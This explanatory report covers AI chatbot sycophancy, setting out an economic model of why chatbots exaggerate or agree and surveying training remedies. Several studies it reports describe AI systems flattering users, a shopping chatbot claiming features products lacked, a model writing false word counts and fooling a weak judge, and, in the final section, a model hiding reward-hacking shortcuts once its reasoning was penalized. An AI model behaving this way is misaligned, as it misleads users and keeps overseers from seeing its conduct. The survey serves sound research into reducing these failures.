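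A company advertises how well its chatbot does on, say, difficult mathematics, and a user asks it about property prices. The company knows the chatbot is less reliable on that subject but wants it to look as good as advertised. When training the chatbot, the company chooses a rule for turning what the chatbot has worked out into an answer. The user knows this rule but doesn't know whether the chatbot answering her is as good as advertised or weaker.

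An honest answer combines the user's existing belief with new evidence:

honest answer = user's belief + β × (evidence − user's belief)

Here β is the chatbot's reliability, between 0 and 1. Suppose the user believes a house is worth $300,000 and the evidence points to $400,000. An honest chatbot with a reliability of 0.97 would estimate $397,000, and one with a reliability of 0.3 would estimate $330,000. The less reliable chatbot's honest answers stay closer to what users already believe because its evidence deserves less weight.

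A weak chatbot can therefore look more reliable by exaggerating. If its answers are as widely spread as those of a strong chatbot, the user learns little from an answer about which one she has, even though she knows the company's rule. When users check every answer at the same rate, the company does best to multiply each honest departure from the user's belief by a factor k, which solves:

1/k − (β_L / β_H) × k = a × β_L / (1 − β_H) × (k − 1)

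β_L is the chatbot's real reliability on the subject, β_H is the advertised reliability, and a is the share of answers users check. The left side is the benefit of exaggerating a little more, which makes the answers look more like a strong chatbot's. The right side is the cost, because a check will tend to find the answer further from the truth. At k = 1, which is honesty, the cost is zero and the benefit is positive, so some exaggeration always pays.

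| Share of answers checked | k | Answer about the house |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | $354,000 |
| 25% | 1.19 | $336,000 |
| 100% | 1.06 | $332,000 |

More checking brings the chatbot's answer closer to the honest answer of $330,000, but never reaches it. At every rate of checking, the chatbot moves away from the user's opinion, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

The result can reverse if users check surprising answers more often. A check tends to hurt the weaker chatbot even when it is honest, because its answers are usually further from the truth than a strong chatbot's. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers towards what the user already believes. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, users almost never check answers that match their beliefs and check about a quarter of very surprising ones. With the same reliabilities as in the table, the company then does best by moving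 about 85 per cent of answers towards the user's belief. It still benefits from exaggerating the most surprising ones, because moving those slightly closer would hardly reduce the chance of a check.

In an older theory by Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, agreeing with the audience makes a source look good without any such pattern of checking. As Cheng and Reshidi explain, the difference is that a source in the older theory can only name one of two possibilities. Suppose readers think there is an 80 per cent chance that A is true. A perfect newspaper would report A 80 per cent of the time. An honest newspaper that is right 70 per cent of the time would report it less often:

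0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

The weaker newspaper can look better by more often reporting A, the answer its readers expect. When answers are numbers, a better source gives bolder ones, so a weaker source has to exaggerate to imitate it. The two theories also differ on remedies. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when readers receive independent evidence about the truth. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, independent checks can encourage sycophancy if users make them mainly when an answer surprises them.

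### How to test the checking theory

Cheng and Reshidi's theory could explain why models are more sycophantic on some subjects than others. They cite a 2026 study by Çelebi and colleagues in which models accepted a self-described expert's wrong answers more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. But that pattern only weakly supports the theory, because raters are also less able to recognize a wrong answer about law, and ordinary preference training could produce the same result.

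A more distinctive prediction is that, for a given advertised reliability, sycophancy should be rare on subjects where the model is nearly as reliable as advertised or has almost no relevant information, and more common on subjects in between. Researchers could test this by measuring one model's accuracy and sycophancy across many subjects. They would have to measure sycophancy as the distance between the model's answer and its own best estimate, since the theory does not cover praise or a flattering tone.

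The theory also predicts that some answers will exaggerate how wrong the user is. Simply learning to agree with people would not explain this. Researchers could look for the exaggeration by asking models for numerical estimates while varying how far the user's stated belief is from the evidence.

Neither test would show whether checking was the cause. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model with simulated users who judge only how reliable it seems and never reward agreement. The first copy's users would check answers at random, and the second copy's users would mostly check surprising ones. If the theory is right, the first copy will learn to exaggerate, and the second will learn to agree as long as its users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than other answers. It would also help to know whether real users check an answer more often when it contradicts them,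 because the explanation depends on this.

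## Changes to model training that reduce sycophancy

Reformers of human advice markets have changed who judges advisers, what advisers are rewarded for and when the judging happens. AI developers can make similar changes to preference training, often more easily, because they design the reward. Most published experiments on these changes use small models that anyone can download and retrain, so they are better evidence of how a remedy works than of how much it would help a commercial chatbot.

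### Who rates the answers

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own questions. If they are right, developers could reduce sycophancy by having independent annotators rate the answers. For example, a user who believes that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, and asks a question that assumes it, will tend to prefer an answer that fits her belief because she thinks it is correct. An independent annotator may not share the mistake. This resembles Gujarat's decision to stop factories from choosing their own auditors, since both take a choice away from someone with a stake in the result.

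Independent annotators would not remove every reason to reward agreement. Some may prefer an answer because it sounds supportive, even if they know the user is wrong.

No study appears to have tested the conjecture, but existing data would allow a first attempt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment collection, for which 3,603 annotators rated answers first to questions they were given and then to questions they wrote themselves. Researchers could fit one reward model to each set of ratings and compare how highly each model scores answers that agree with false beliefs. The comparison would be imperfect, because the two sets cover different questions and the annotators' own questions always came second. A better experiment would have the person who wrote each question and a stranger rate the same answers.

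### Written principles instead of raters

A developer can also write down how a model should behave and have another model judge which answers comply. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, discourages sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Gemma, a Google model, use the constitution to choose between answers. They then fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each behaviour on a list. The weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward model favoured sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it.

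Because the weights were visible, the researchers could correct this. They refitted the reward model so that no undesirable behaviour could have a positive weight and no desirable one a negative weight. Gemma's choices could still determine how much each behaviour mattered. The correction works only as well as the grading, since even a large penalty has no effect if the grader misses the sycophancy in an answer.

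Models can also pass on sycophancy through examples that look harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the training of OLMo 3, an open model that learns from pairs of answers written by two other models. The ratio between those two models' rates of sycophantic agreement strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became, although none of the examples openly showed such agreement. Filtering the examples did not solve the problem unless it removed a large part of the data. Developers therefore need to test the models that write the examples as well as inspect the examples.

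### Penalizing agreement

Another approach keeps the existing ratings but subtracts points when an answer agrees with a false belief. It resembles fining an auditor for a false report. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops preference training from adding sycophancy:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here β is the optimization pressure. The term m₁ is the average of e^(β × score) over the agreeing answers the model might give before training, and m₀ is the same average over corrections. If the formula gives a negative value, no penalty is needed for that question.

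In the earlier example, training raised a model's rate of agreement from 40 to 64 per cent. The pressure was 2, m₁ was 7.39 and m₀ was 2.72, so the formula gives a penalty of 0.5. With this penalty, agreeing answers score the same as corrections, so training favours neither.

| Penalty | Score of agreeing answers | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
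| 1 | 0 | 20% |

A penalty of 0.5 leaves the model agreeing with the false belief as often as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues chose that target because it changes the rest of the training as little as possible. Reducing sycophancy below its starting level requires a larger penalty. The right size also varies between questions, but calculating it for each one would be impractical, so the researchers suggest using a single penalty, which will correct too much on some questions and too little on others.

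The penalty also requires a detector that can detect both whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees. Agreement is hard to detect when an answer endorses a view only by leaving out the objections. If the detector in the example misses one agreeing answer in five, a penalty of 0.5 reduces agreement only to 47 per cent, and the share of agreeing answers that it misses rises from a fifth to two fifths.

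In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognize sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They then asked a chatbot to comment on 300 poems, using prompts in which the user liked the poem, disliked it or gave no opinion. For each prompt, they kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments.

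Choosing from more comments made the chatbot's praise depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less when the penalty was added. However, the researchers only selected among finished comments, so the chatbot could not learn ways around the probe. They also left the effect on overall quality for later work.

A related method removes the pattern associated with agreement from the reward model's internal activity. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the method's effects were inconsistent. The table shows how often reward models that otherwise favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one the user suggested, before and after removing the pattern.

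| Reward model | School mathematics | MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | BigBench, a mixed set of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% → 22.3% | 21.9% → 19.4%* | 36.5% → 16.0%* |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% → 46.9% | 23.9% → 22.3%* | 30.5% → 17.7%* |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% → 88.7%* | 50.0% → 36.2%* | 55.4% → 52.4%* |

*Statistically significant.

The same training change more than halved sycophancy in one case and increased it in another, so a developer would have to test it on each kind of question.

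### Rewarding accuracy and honest confidence

When answers are easy to check, a developer can reward accuracy directly, as the Gujarat trial did when it paid auditors for matching the back-checks. But a model that earns a point for each correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also asked the model how confident it was and used this reward:

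reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its average reward by setting q = p. Its average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p².

Suppose a model's own answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the user insists on one with a 10 per cent chance. The model's average reward is 0.81 if it gives its own answer and states 90 per cent confidence. If it agrees with the user, its average reward is 0.01 when it states 10 per cent confidence and −0.80 when it claims to be certain.

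The formula for scoring confidence has to be chosen carefully. A common alternative, the logarithmic score, penalizes uncertain answers so heavily that a model could score higher by being wrong on purpose. If its best answer had a 50% chance of being right, the model would score about −0.19 on average by giving that answer and stating 50% confidence, but it could score 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence.

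Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They compared their reward with one based only on correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

| | Reward for correctness alone | Reward for correctness and confidence |
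|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on those sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The model's stated confidence became much more accurate, with little or no loss in the accuracy of its answers. The study did not measure sycophancy, so it does not show whether the stated confidence would stay accurate when a user pushed back. The reward can also only be used on questions with known answers, which rules out most advice about jobs and relationships.

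*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) avoids the need for known correct answers by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method first proposed for surveys. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be in the group. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect others to agree with a user's hint, agreeing with it adds little to their score.

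The researchers proved that, in a large enough group, a sycophantic answer earns a lower reward on average than an honest one. In their experiments, sycophancy seemed to fall because rarer answers earned a higher reward. Rare answers can be wrong, however, and the researchers aimed to reduce sycophancy, not to raise accuracy.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Like students rating a course, people usually rate a chatbot's advice before they know how useful it will be. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried the equivalent of the delayed student questionnaire. In the main test, a chatbot advised shoppers who could not see all the product details. One version was trained on ratings that simulated shoppers gave right after the conversation. The other was trained on ratings they gave after a language model had simulated what followed their decision, such as finding out that a new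 television lacked 8K resolution.

With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to say that products had features they lacked, and satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' results got worse. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and results both improved. The simulation did not have to be perfect, because its errors did not depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot could not raise its rating by creating false hopes.

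The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement for a product, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. The benefit score was −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
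|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both chatbots, so an ordinary survey would not have revealed the difference. Both chatbots were based on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024.

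The effect on sycophancy outside shopping was much smaller. On a general benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the version trained on delayed ratings 0.667.

This remedy is also unusually well suited to shopping, because buyers eventually learned whether the product met their requirement. A patient who takes a needless antibiotic for a cold, however, may still rate the doctor highly a month later. A simulation could show the patient recovering just as quickly without the drug, but only if the model running it already contained the information that antibiotics do not cure colds.

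### Hiding or reversing the user's opinion

An adviser who does not know what the customer wants to hear cannot tailor the advice to it. The proposal to have insurance advisers judge products before learning their bonus follows the same logic. Chatbot users can likewise withhold their opinions, or software can rephrase their questions, but rewriting questions in the third person had mixed results on the ELEPHANT benchmark.

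Prompting a model to consider the opposite opinion can also reduce sycophancy. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much six models' agreement shifted when the user's wording favoured or opposed a claim. The shift was larger when the user sounded more committed to the view. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the shift moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced it almost to zero, and they still responded to real evidence.

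This remedy requires no retraining. However, the measure compares a model's answers only with each other, so a model could score well on it by giving the same wrong answer each time.

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whatever the user believes. This is like paying advisers more when an audit study shows that they treat customers alike if only their opinions differ. Papadatos and Freedman describe an early attempt by Wei and colleagues, who trained models on questions paired with correct answers that did not depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20 per cent on questions about language research, the subject of the training, but the improvement did not carry over to politics or philosophy.

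A newer version, from *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), generalized better. It divided the reward into five parts: resisting pressure, staying faithful to the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding mere agreement and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models trained this way. It also fell by up to 17 percentage points on a separate test, not included in the training, in which users suggested an answer.

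### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reward for admitting misconduct. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, OpenAI asked it to list the instructions it should have followed and report whether it had followed them. A separate reward model scored this "confession" only for honesty, and the confession could not change the reward for the original answer.

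In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even where the count was wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compare this confession method to an "anonymous tip line" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Unlike most human wrongdoers, a model that reports itself keeps the reward it got from the misconduct.

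Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4 per cent of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those that followed instructions. If the model had misbehaved in 20 per cent of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of that misbehaviour.

OpenAI also trained a model with a judge weak enough for the model to fool. Over training, the judge gave the main answers higher accuracy scores while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that the judge will accept.

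Confessions could show a developer that a model had agreed with a user against its own evidence, but OpenAI does not report a separate result for sycophancy. Confessions do not prevent bad answers, so a user who never sees the confession is still misled. The model also failed to confess some mistakes, usually because it had misunderstood the instructions or not noticed its error.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) warns that training the same model to answer and to confess could make its ordinary answers worse. It instead assigns honest reporting to an add-on that stays off while the main model answers. This separation resembles the credit rating agency's separate monitoring team.

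### Models that stop listening to evidence

A user who disagrees with a chatbot is sometimes right, so training the chatbot to stand firm can do harm. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this harm in four small models. When a model answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. When it answered wrongly, they gave it relevant evidence, presented either as a plain reference note or as something the user thought. The table shows the results before any new training, averaged over four sets of questions.

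| Model | Abandoned a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user presented the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The models often yielded to users without evidence, but they also made less use of good evidence when it was presented as the user's opinion. A good remedy would lower the values in the first column and raise those in the other two.

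Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1 became 32.9 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer, but also 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong one after reading the note. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training reduced unjustified changes by 41.9 points and increased justified ones by 9.6, so it does not always make a model less likely to correct wrong answers. Qwen3, which had resisted pressure best before the training, resisted it less well afterward on all four sets.

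Training on both skills together helped, but it still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components were involved in both kinds of change, which may be why weakening one often weakens the other. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found a trade-off between reducing factual sycophancy and preserving useful updating, and describes separating them as an open goal.

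Models may be better at separating sycophancy from self-correction when they can reason at length. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction when a model was cut off before it finished reasoning. When the model had enough room to reason, the two became distinct, and users' objections led to more self-correction than sycophancy. Tests that allow only short replies may therefore overstate both how sycophantic models are and how much self-correction is lost by reducing sycophancy.

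How much a developer should worry about each kind of error also depends on how often the model's first answer is right. A model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. Objections then raise its overall accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

### Penalties that hide the problem

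Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. Penalizing misconduct found in the reasoning can make it harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. The run was not part of the training of any released model.

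During training, the model's use of terms associated with reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) fell by 61 per cent, but signs of such shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the reasoning was not used to calculate the reward, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

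The run did not test sycophancy, but penalizing reasoning such as "the user seems to want agreement" could similarly teach the model to stop writing such sentences while still agreeing. Penalizing only the final answer would put less pressure on the reasoning, but the model could still learn forms of agreement that the detector misses, much as Indian insurance agents switched to policies whose commissions they did not have to disclose.
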